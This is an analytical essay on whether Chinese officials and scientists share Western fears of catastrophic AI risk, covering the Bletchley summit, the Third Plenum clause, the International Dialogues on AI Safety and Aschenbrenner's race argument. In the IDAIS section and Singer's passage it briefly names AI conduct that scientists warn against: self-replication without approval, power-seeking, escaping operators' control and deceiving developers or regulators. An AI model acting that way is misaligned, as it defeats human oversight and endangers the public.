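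Washington's position is less clear. Air Street Press mentioned reports that the United States, the European Union and Japan had objected to China's presence. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in showing Western support, later claimed that President Joe Biden's top science adviser had called the invitation a "terrific idea".

### Xi's initiative

On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the summit, Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), a set of Chinese proposals for governing AI worldwide. Western supporters of engagement most often quoted its statement that research and development organisations should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The same paragraph calls for testing based on levels of risk and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. Elsewhere the initiative refers to "unpredictable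 risks", says that the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity", and calls for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised crime.

Other paragraphs read like a complaint against the United States. The drafters opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, as well as "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. They wanted all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and the technology to be publicly available on open-source terms. The American government had tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips the day before Xi spoke, and Chatham House took the passage on coercive measures as an apparent reference to those controls. ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* called the timing "striking" and argued that China had begun to use such statements of values to advance its interests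 abroad.

The chip controls explain the initiative's paragraph about supply chains very well, but not its sentence about human control. According to the summary in ETO AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had already told the Security Council in July that AI must stay under human control. The science ministry's expert committee had written nearly the same thing in 2021, so Chinese officials held this position before that autumn's dispute. It is unclear how much they meant by it, since the initiative doesn't mention systems that resist correction and wouldn't oblige a Chinese company to do anything.

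### What China signed at Bletchley Park

China sent Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology and a former AI researcher. Much of his speech on 1 November followed Xi's initiative closely, and journalists emphasised different parts of it. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, headlined its report *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Reuters led with China's willingness to talk about regulation and also reported Wu's remarks on equal rights to AI and open access. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the think tank CNAS, interpreted those remarks as a defence of open release, which benefits China, and a protest against the chip controls.

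*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which China and 28 other parties agreed that day, went much further on catastrophic risk than Xi's initiative had. It affirmed that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Such harm could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the signatories said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Western safety researchers had been describing these risks for years in similar language.

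The commitments were much weaker. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response and keep talking. They also recognised that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", so a government could sign without changing its laws or how it tested AI.

The next day a smaller group agreed that governments and companies would work together on testing the next generation of AI models, both before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participating governments as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the European Union. China is not on the list. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* then reported that Wu had attended the meeting, though the British had left him off the list of participants and he did not appear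 in the group photograph. The Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not joined the testing agreement.

Wu's absence from the agreement could mean either that China refused to have its models tested or that it was excluded. Nobody can tell which without knowing whether Britain seriously offered China a place. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) called Wu's unannounced attendance notable but necessary, given China's importance in AI.

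Some supporters of the summit overstated what had happened. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023) that Britain had persuaded China to sign "the joint commitment on predeployment testing". Carnegie staff had helped the British government with parts of the summit and had argued for such a commitment. Cuéllar seems to have conflated the first day's declaration with the second day's agreement. The mistake matters because a promise to have Chinese models tested before release would have been far better evidence of concern than the declaration.

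Sunak recalled in his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that some people had said Britain should not invite China and others that it would never get China's agreement. "Both were wrong," he said. China's signature refuted the second group, but it could not refute Truss's prediction that China would not keep its promises, because the declaration contained hardly any promise that a country could break. Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* concluded that Sunak appeared to have ridden out the controversy over China, a judgement about British politics.

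Specialists who spoke to Time that week were more careful than the politicians. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) reported that Drexel was surprised that prominent Chinese academics had signed a paper calling for tighter regulation just before the summit, since the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions. Drexel suspected that officials had approved it in advance. He said this could mean that the officials were worried too, or that joining the discussion helped Beijing in other ways, "at the very least" by giving Chinese developers more time. He also suggested that if China's leaders decided the chip controls would prevent them from keeping up, they might press for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down.

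Drexel's broader objection came from American diplomats, who had told him that China regularly puts its rivalry with the United States ahead of common problems such as climate change and space debris. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied with the example of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Washington and Moscow both supported while on very bad terms. That example shows that rivals can cooperate when both see an interest in it, but it doesn't address Drexel's doubt that China would see AI safety as such an interest. Drexel left open whether Chinese leaders actually feared a catastrophe.

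### The talks in Geneva

Biden and Xi met in California two weeks after Bletchley and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement. In its account, the United States mentioned concern about misuse of AI, including by China, while China used its own to protest against American restrictions on the technology.

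This was roughly what Drexel had led readers to expect, although the Americans also raised a wider grievance at the meeting. A government can attend such a meeting because it fears AI, because it wants the chip controls lifted, or for both reasons. Sheehan did not use the talks as evidence when he made his case three months later.

### How Sheehan built his case

Sheehan's article of 27 August 2024 is the fullest contemporary argument that concern about catastrophic risk had reached the Chinese government. He opened by claiming "mounting evidence that China does indeed share these concerns". In the rest of the article, he tried to show that the concern had spread from scientists to a ministry and then to the Party's top leaders.

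Sheehan began by describing how little official attention frontier AI risks had received. He saw the science ministry's non-binding ethical norms of 2021 as the first hint that worries about frontier AI had entered official documents. The internet regulator's first AI rules required companies to evaluate their algorithms for *anquan*, but the purpose was to stop politically sensitive content and protect certain economic and social rights. Up to this point, Sheehan's account is nearly the same as Air Street Press's.

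The release of ChatGPT was the turning point. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on frontier AI safety, and senior figures, including a former president of the search company Baidu, began to speak publicly about the danger. That October Andrew Yao and Xue Lan joined Western scientists in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao and three other Chinese scientists also signed the first of several joint statements with Western colleagues.

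Sheehan then connected the scientists to the state through the advice that senior academics give to Chinese officials. He argued that as more scientists spoke out, the Party and government began to make clearer and stronger statements. He put Xi's initiative first among these because it turned the wording of one ministry's committee into a principle that the top leadership had endorsed. But ChatGPT, the British summit and the chip controls all came in the same twelve months, and any of them could have prompted officials to say more about AI.

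He wrote that China's attendance at Bletchley and its signing of the declaration were "significant markers but still not definitive evidence" of the leadership's views. He reasoned that the declaration put no new requirements on anyone and that China had other reasons to be there, such as its fear of being excluded from rule-making.

The evidence from the first half of 2024 came mostly from outside government. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers of large models, became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May. Yao and another senior Chinese scientist, Zhang Yaqin, advised on the international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio led. University groups were publishing more technical work on making frontier systems reliable and keeping them aligned with human intentions.

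In July the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai gave these concerns their largest platform so far. The state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab and a group of influential policy advisers proposed there that governments should fund safety tools and share them widely as public goods. The conference's official declaration, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), referred to "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics". There is reason for caution about anything said from the stage. Sheehan, who spoke at the conference, later told Colville that the organisers very much wanted foreigners there and wanted to show them that China was open, responsible about AI and ahead in some areas.

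### The clause in the Third Plenum decision

A few weeks later, the Party's leaders issued the Third Plenum's decision, on which Sheehan's argument about the leadership mainly depends. They wrote it mainly for the Party and the bureaucracy, not foreign diplomats, so impressing the West is a less likely motive for it than for the initiative or the Bletchley signature. The decision called for AI safety oversight, and Sheehan told Colville that no earlier policy document at so high a level had referred to AI safety in the sense of public safety.

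The clause is one line long and the leaders did not define the term, so Sheehan inferred its meaning from the items around it. It appears beside food safety and biological hazards, which he thought ruled out a reference to censorship. The subsection is part of a large section on national security risks and also covers emergency response and "disaster prevention, mitigation, and relief". He therefore compared the threats the leaders had in mind to industrial disasters and dangers to public health.

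He mentioned a weak point in his argument but did not pursue it. The clause comes immediately after a call to strengthen the cybersecurity system, so it could be about attacks on AI systems or attacks carried out with them. Those dangers are serious but more familiar than a system that escapes its operators.

The Party's later explanations did not settle whether the government shared the concern. An official explainer listed AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the frontier risks that Western researchers discuss. An opinion article in People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, was closer to those researchers' concerns, though it has less authority than an official explainer. Its author wrote about the safety risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep general-purpose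 models controllable.

Sheehan's conclusion about the leadership was therefore more modest than his opening sentence. He wrote that the Party was thinking about AI safety in the context of large-scale threats to the public and planned to do something about them, but that "exactly which risks" it had in mind remained unclear. He also cited a common saying among Chinese policy advisers that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. He expected catching up with the United States to remain a top priority for China while its work on safety grew. He still considered a binding international agreement "a long shot".

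Three weeks later, talking to Colville, he sounded somewhat surer. He said the past couple of months had brought some of the strongest signs yet that top Party leaders were paying attention to AI safety, and that some of the plenum explainers used terms previously used for large industrial accidents. But Chinese entrepreneurs had told him that the internet regulator was still "very, very hands-on", testing their models constantly and revising almost daily what counted as unacceptable content. He did not expect a general AI law for at least two years. In 2024, then, the state had a working system for controlling what models said, but only a one-line statement that it intended to supervise their safety.

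Sheehan also proposed a way to test his reading. If the government created something like the British and American AI safety institutes, he wrote, the new body's mission and powers would show how seriously officials took frontier risks. Within a year, China had a self-described counterpart to those institutes. The Carnegie Endowment judged in June 2025 that creating this body had raised the standing of experts who "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks, and that a recent speech by Xi suggested these experts "may be influencing" the leadership. By then, the regulation Sheehan was waiting for had not yet followed.

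### Writers who were more confident

Two days before Sheehan's article appeared, The Economist addressed a similar question for a much larger audience in *Is Xi Jinping an AI Doomer?* (2024). The article described a Chinese elite divided between people who wanted to press ahead with AI and people who feared it, and treated the plenum as the clearest signal so far that Xi took the second group seriously. The plenum's decision is a collective Party document, and Sheehan had been careful not to attribute a view to Xi personally, so The Economist's reading is stronger in that respect.

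Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, was the most confident of the specialists. He wrote *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) in October, as the new British foreign secretary, David Lammy, travelled to China. Singer argued that "the highest echelons of China's leadership are increasingly wary of catastrophic AI risks" and that these risks were now "seen as a national security imperative" there. He recommended that Britain and China prepare jointly for AI emergencies, agree on levels of risk beyond which nobody should develop or deploy a model, and fund independent research into how to verify safety tests.

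Singer had evidence that Sheehan had not used. The premier, Li Qiang, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had both explicitly called for measures to prevent a loss of human control. This is better evidence than the plenum clause on the question the clause leaves open, because it names the danger and comes from two of the most senior people in the government. It is weaker in that Wang's job is to represent China abroad, and Singer neither quoted the two men nor described the occasion, so his readers could not tell whether they were addressing foreigners or instructing officials at home.

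He also cited a study guide to the plenum, edited by Xi and three senior advisers, that stressed the importance of AI safety and linked it to national security. Singer took the link as a sign of seriousness. It probably is one, but it does not show which danger the leadership had in mind. A national security context had led Sheehan to read the leadership's older formula about *anquan* as a demand for sovereign control.

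Singer overstated the record in one place, writing that the plenum had underscored the need for "a regulatory body" for AI safety. The leaders had called only for a system of supervision, which existing ministries could run jointly.

Singer's other argument did not depend on Chinese documents. He wrote that no government wants terrorists to make a biological weapon with the help of a frontier model, whoever built it, and that no government wants a system in its armed forces or power grid that deceives its own developers. This is a persuasive reason to try talking to China, but it shows what any sensible government ought to fear, not whether China's leaders had thought about it. At the end of the passage, Singer wrote more cautiously of "a growing body of evidence" that the leadership was aware of the risks and was considering how to deal with them. He also acknowledged clear limits to cooperation,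 including China's requirement that AI-generated content reflect socialist values and the danger that technical exchanges would improve Chinese capabilities.

Even the China specialists who argued most strongly that China's government shared the concern did not consider the question settled. The firmer statements came from people who had a summit or a policy to defend.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

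On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also spoke of the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had wanted this kind of pledge from Beijing in 2021. Sheehan and Singer both wrote before the Lima meeting.

In two ways, the statement was stronger evidence than Bletchley that China's government shared Western concerns. Xi made it himself, and it concerned one specific decision that could kill millions of people. But it included no means of verification, and it required neither leader to give anything up unless he had intended to let an AI system order a launch. It also addressed a different fear from the one in Sheehan's article. Any leader who thinks current AI is unreliable has reason to keep it out of the nuclear chain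 of command, even if he has never worried that a more capable system might escape human control.

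## Unofficial dialogues and what Western participants concluded from them

Government statements, such as the one in Lima, did not show whether anyone close to the Chinese leadership feared an AI system escaping its operators' control. Western scientists who talked privately with Chinese colleagues often came home convinced that some people there did. Many of these conversations took place in Track II dialogues, where experts from two countries meet unofficially, or in Track 1.5 talks, which officials also join.

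### How an unofficial dialogue works

A nonprofit, a university or a foundation normally convenes an unofficial dialogue, raises the money and chooses whom to invite. It looks for experts whom officials at home will listen to. The talks are private, and participants usually agree not to reveal who said what, so a government adviser can test an idea without committing the government to it. Afterwards the group may publish a joint statement. Participants also brief officials, so a minister hears one person's impression of what others said.

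Supporters of AI dialogues point to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the conferences with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other agreements. The precedent shows that such meetings can matter, but scientists discussing AI have a harder task. When the first Pugwash conference met in 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs and knew how destructive the weapons were. No government has seen an AI catastrophe, and scientists in both the United States and China still disagree about whether one is likely.

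In dialogues with China, the Western side has most of the money and the Chinese state controls access. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent safety groups in China have almost nothing. A 2016 Chinese law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in the country or work through an approved partner, under the oversight of the public security authorities. A Western group can't easily hold a meeting in Beijing that officials dislike. Officials who allow a meeting may share the concern about AI risk, or they may only find the contact with foreigners useful.

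### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The main series on catastrophic risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023, and ended less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The scientists who convened it were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Yaqin, the former Baidu president who had founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. FAR AI, an American nonprofit that does safety research, organised it with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts policy discussions. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the aim was to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for cooperation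 against worst-case outcomes, including human extinction.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists 19 people under the resulting statement. They called for coordinated global action to stop uncontrolled frontier development from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity". The conveners' remarks in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* differ in tone. Of the two Chinese conveners, Zhang asked governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, and Yao spoke of working together as a global community. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate that their approach was safe before they trained a system, and Russell said that developers who could not do this should not be able to build one. Zhang and Yao supported the common warning but did not repeat the toughest Western demand, though a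 few sentences from a press release are thin evidence of their views.

The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced a more specific statement, which named five "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping people to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, and misleading its designers or regulators about any of these. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* records that Geoffrey Hinton and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, joined Yao in signing it.

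Zhang Peng's signature mattered in a different way from a professor's because he could change what a leading developer did. Two months later, his company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. In *Nathan Goes to China*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz treats it as a real failure that the Chinese signatories never published frameworks for managing frontier risks. His best guess is that Chinese companies regard setting standards as the government's job and would feel they were overstepping. That would explain the missing frameworks without implying that Zhang Peng was insincere, although the commitment remains unmet.

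At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the participants turned to enforcing the red lines. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024) summarises their requests to states: AI safety institutes, preparation for emergencies, a framework requiring developers to show that their models were safe, and independent research into how outsiders could verify such claims. According to IT-Online, the emergency proposal called for national AI safety authorities to work together under international agreements, because the participants thought that highly capable systems would probably arrive in the coming decades and might arrive imminently.

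The organisers also used the Venice meeting to try to reach governments. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the scientists spent the first half working on their statement. Policy experts, including former heads of state, joined for the second half, and the scientists presented the statement to them. Zhang Yaqin said at the meeting that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' results as a credible reference when making policy and regulations. If he was right, the meetings had influenced Beijing, but he was a convener with reason to think well of the series, and he did not name a policy in that remark.

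Influence of this kind is hard to trace even where the wording matches. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang said, in answer to a question at Davos, that there are red lines AI must not cross if people are to avoid existential risks, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) by Concordia AI, an independent organisation in Beijing that studies AI safety and governance. Li spoke two months before the scientists signed their own red lines, so he can't have taken the phrase from their statement, though he may have heard it from the same people. He was also speaking to an international audience.

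IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings, the most recent held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Hinton and Yao were again the leading names. The meeting was about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and the participants again urged governments to cooperate.

### Other channels

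Older channels focused more on war. From 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University ran a dialogue on AI and national security, in which Fu Ying took part. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, met Xi in Beijing in July 2023. That October he and Graham Allison of Harvard argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States and China should begin to discuss limits on AI, as the nuclear powers had discussed limits on their weapons. Few Americans had Kissinger's access to Chinese leaders, but the article is better evidence of his own aims than of their fears about AI.

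AI companies also held their own talks with Chinese experts. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met them in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm, convened the talks, and Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions sent representatives. Officials in Washington, London and Beijing reportedly knew about the meetings. The newspaper described a shared concern about misinformation and social cohesion, and an interest in safety research. Chinese censors and Western safety researchers can both worry about misinformation, so we can infer little from that agreement about Chinese views on loss of control.

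Singapore has become another meeting place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) includes a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. The first edition, in 2025, came out of a conference that brought together researchers from American AI companies and Chinese universities.

In May 2024 Concordia counted eight AI-focused dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of them mainly about frontier AI safety. There were at least 40 dialogues of all kinds between China and the United States alone. The participants were mostly foreign policy and military specialists, with fewer scientists, company representatives or experts in fields such as biosecurity. A former American diplomat could have spent years in such meetings without hearing a Chinese computer scientist talk about loss of control, which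 was most of what Russell or Bengio heard. This probably explains some of their disagreement about what "the Chinese" think.

### The signatures and the papers

Western readers who did not attend the dialogues could also learn what these scientists thought from public documents. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Several signatories lived in China, including Zhang Yaqin and Yi Zeng. That October Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote the paper on extreme risks with Hinton and Bengio. Yao put his name to both this paper and the Ditchley statement, so these two apparently separate signs of Chinese concern, a few days apart, came partly from the same person. Zhang and Zeng had also signed the May statement before they signed the one at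 Ditchley. The three documents are therefore closer to repeated statements by one group than to independent evidence of Chinese concern.

Concordia published a broader account, its first report on the state of AI safety in China, on 23 October 2023, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, an issue of its newsletter. The report ran to about 160 pages and started from the premise, quoted in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, that international understanding of Chinese thinking on the subject "remains limited". Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with others at the Bletchley summit, and his staff briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Brookings, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Google DeepMind. Many people in Western policy circles were now getting most of their figures on Chinese AI safety from this one small organisation in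 Beijing.

The best-known figures come from the second edition, in May 2024. Concordia found that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from an average of six a month over the seven months before that. It identified 11 main research groups, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The first edition had listed 13, but Concordia had since tightened its criteria to require a senior researcher with at least three relevant papers.

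These figures depend on what Concordia counted as safety research. It included work on alignment and resistance to attack, but also watermarking and deepfake detection. Among the papers it described, a Tianjin University test for "power-seeking" in models is close to what Hinton and Yao worry about, but a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark that checks models for Chinese values such as harmony is not. The total therefore overstates the amount of research aimed at preventing catastrophe. However, Concordia also left out papers on smaller models, some of which might help researchers control larger ones.

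Chinese output had grown to 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution, which took the figure from the database accompanying Concordia's 2026 edition, released in July. Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. He puts the Chinese increase at more than tenfold, from a couple of papers a month in 2023. Measured from Concordia's earlier average of six a month, the increase is about ninefold. According to ChinaTalk, the Shanghai AI Lab accounts for roughly one in ten of the papers in the database.

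Politeness to foreigners is an unlikely explanation for so much safety research. The growth might partly reflect the general expansion of AI research in China, and without a count of all the papers on large models, nobody can say whether safety's share has grown. University researchers also publish on topics that journals and conferences reward. Even so, Western critics can no longer say that the field barely exists in China, as Ding's 2018 figures gave them reason to suspect.

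### From conversations to conclusions

Some listeners drew much stronger conclusions than their Chinese sources had. In May 2024 Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng appeared on a podcast from the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation separate from the Carnegie Endowment. The introduction to the Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) says that the Chinese government and AI community are "well-aware of the risks" and working to tackle them, and that international coordination is "therefore quite possible".

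Concordia's report, published five days later, was less positive about the government. It found that China's top leaders were promoting AI development and safety together "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". The government had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months, and the influential industry associations were mainly studying content and data security. The Carnegie Council also drew its conclusion too quickly, because two governments can know about a danger and still refuse to limit themselves.

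Labenz reached a similarly warm conclusion two years later, after two weeks in China in July 2026. He decided that the Chinese AI safety community was "just like us". He had gone to test the common American argument that safety rules are pointless because China will ignore them. He paid for the trip himself, though Anthropic sponsors his podcast. At Tsinghua he attended the launch of a research hub whose speakers named safety centres in Berkeley and London as models to follow. Researchers there presented work that cited METR and Apollo Research, two Western organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour. He began the podcast episode with the evidence against his case, that Chinese models had weaker safeguards than the leading American ones.

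Labenz asked a widely published AI safety professor whether Chinese colleagues traded estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe over lunch, as people do in San Francisco. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that. He also said that they did not read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario of runaway AI, because it was "too political". Labenz kept his sources anonymous, so listeners can't judge how typical the professor was. But his answer is a reminder that someone can study loss of control as a technical problem without expecting it to happen. Neither counts of papers nor joint statements, which everyone signs in the same words, show which researchers expect it.

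### The objection that the participants were chosen for their concern

The organisers of these dialogues were already worried about AI risk, and they invited others who were. Chinese scientists who dismissed the subject had no reason to spend three days at Ditchley Park and would not have signed the statement. The same few people also kept returning. Yao signed all of the first three statements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* summarises the organisation's forum in Shanghai in the summer of 2026, where the speakers included Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab. A Western scientist could attend such events for three years and form a vivid impression of Chinese concern from the views of perhaps a few dozen people.

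Sceptics on AI safety researchers' forums made a harsher claim. One wrote that neither China's leaders nor the researchers who advised them had any real concern about AI risk. According to this writer, the researchers treated AI safety as a box to tick when dealing with Western academics and privately considered it deranged. The writer gave no evidence of what the researchers thought in private. Another forum writer, who had done business in China, partly disagreed. In his experience, senior officials there, many of them engineers, took technical arguments about safety at face value. Both writers relied on personal impressions, as did the participants in the dialogues.

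Chinese scientists have an incentive to be courteous, though. Foreign co-authors and invitations help a career, and a scientist who talks about the future of humanity alongside Hinton gains some of his prestige. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, accepts that some Chinese experts may speak about safety largely to place themselves in a global class of visionaries. The essay says this is most likely where their interest is recent and has little substance.

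Western participants had their own reasons to take a hopeful view of what they heard. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* argues that the Trump administration's retreat from international AI governance tempted dismayed scientists to look to China as a partner. It also points out that their dismay did not make Beijing's promises more sincere.

### What the advisers' access can establish

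At least some of the scientists said the same things when they were not addressing foreigners, so courtesy alone does not explain their statements. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on speeches and articles in Chinese, many for entirely Chinese audiences. Huang Tiejun, who now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that might improve itself beyond human ability, and said he did not know whether people would meet angels or devils. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of the field in China, told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

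These remarks are limited evidence. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Huang's academy has not been a major producer of safety research, so his worry does not seem to have had much effect on its work. Some of the reasoning is also loose, according to the same essay. But Huang had written about superhuman machines in 2015, eight years before the meeting, so he was not raising the subject there out of politeness.

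The wider objection, that the participants were unrepresentative, is correct. Because they were chosen for their fear of a catastrophe, they can't show how many Chinese scientists share it. But a handful of people is enough to show whether those with that fear can reach the leadership, and the evidence on that is better. The Carnegie Endowment describes Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan as policy entrepreneurs with ties to the government, and Xue advises the State Council. Zhou Bowen has more direct power. According to ChinaTalk, he chairs the working group on AI safety at TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity.

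Organisers choose Chinese participants partly for their access to the government, which makes them useful as messengers but poor evidence of Chinese opinion. That access does not show that the government acts on what they tell it. Concordia AI reported that in September 2026 China's internet regulator flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology as risks, which is a smaller step than requiring tests for them.

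## The case that China is racing and that its safety talk is positioning

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected the United States and China to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and he did not think a safety agreement would prevent it. Over the next eighteen months, a congressional commission, the head of Anthropic and the Trump administration all described AI as a race with China, though they disagreed about what the winner would gain.

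This case rests on two claims, that China is racing and that its safety talk serves some other purpose. The best-known American texts of 2024 and 2025 argue almost entirely for the first. Proof that China is racing does not settle whether its concern about AI risk is sincere, because a state can join a race and still fear where it leads, as Gregory Allen pointed out in 2019.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

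In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay on China in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner began by arguing that superintelligence would compress decades of weapons research into a few years. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology, and its ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, probably even against a country with nuclear weapons. If progress became fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

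He thought China was not yet trying very hard. Its best models matched only the second tier of American laboratories, but he saw a clear way for it to catch up. Huawei's best AI chip cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. Over the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States had, and he expected power to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. He also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could steal their methods or a finished model.

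He said much less about what Chinese leaders thought of the danger. His phrase "once the CCP wakes up to AGI" implies that the government had not yet started to race. He admitted that he did not know the Party's intentions and argued instead from its record, citing the detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and mass surveillance. He acknowledged that the leadership might decide AI threatened its rule and regulate it heavily, but he would not count on that.

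Aschenbrenner called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that a government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. Washington and Moscow could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, he argued, because each kept thousands of warheads and neither would gain much by secretly building a few more. He thought a secret crash programme in AI, by contrast, might give one side a decisive advantage.

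This argument is hard to answer because it holds even if Chinese leaders are completely sincere, but for the same reason it does not support the claim that their safety talk is a pretence. It also depends on how each government weighs the danger of losing the race against the danger of losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner expected the risk of losing control to be worst in a close race, when neither side could risk pausing. If both governments believed that a rushed race would probably end in disaster even for the winner, each would prefer restraint, provided it could check that the other was complying. Aschenbrenner concentrated on the temptation to cheat and did not work through that case.

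His own plan was for the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years and spend part of it on safety, for instance by delaying for six months at a critical point. Once an American victory was certain, they would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if it accepted limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He therefore expected China to cooperate on safety because it had lost the race, whatever its leaders felt about the risk.

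The commentator Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, placed Aschenbrenner about midway between people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who want to build it as fast as possible. Hanania's title also raises the possibility that essays like Aschenbrenner's could start the race they predict. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes an interview in which Aschenbrenner said that the stakes included "whether the CCP survives". A Chinese official who read that would have a reason to race regardless of how dangerous he thought AI was.

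### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The idea of a race to AGI reached Congress as a formal proposal on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commissioners wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a priority rating normally used for urgent military needs. All 12 commissioners approved the report. It appeared three days after Biden and Xi's Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but could not have considered it because the commissioners had finalised the text on 11 October.

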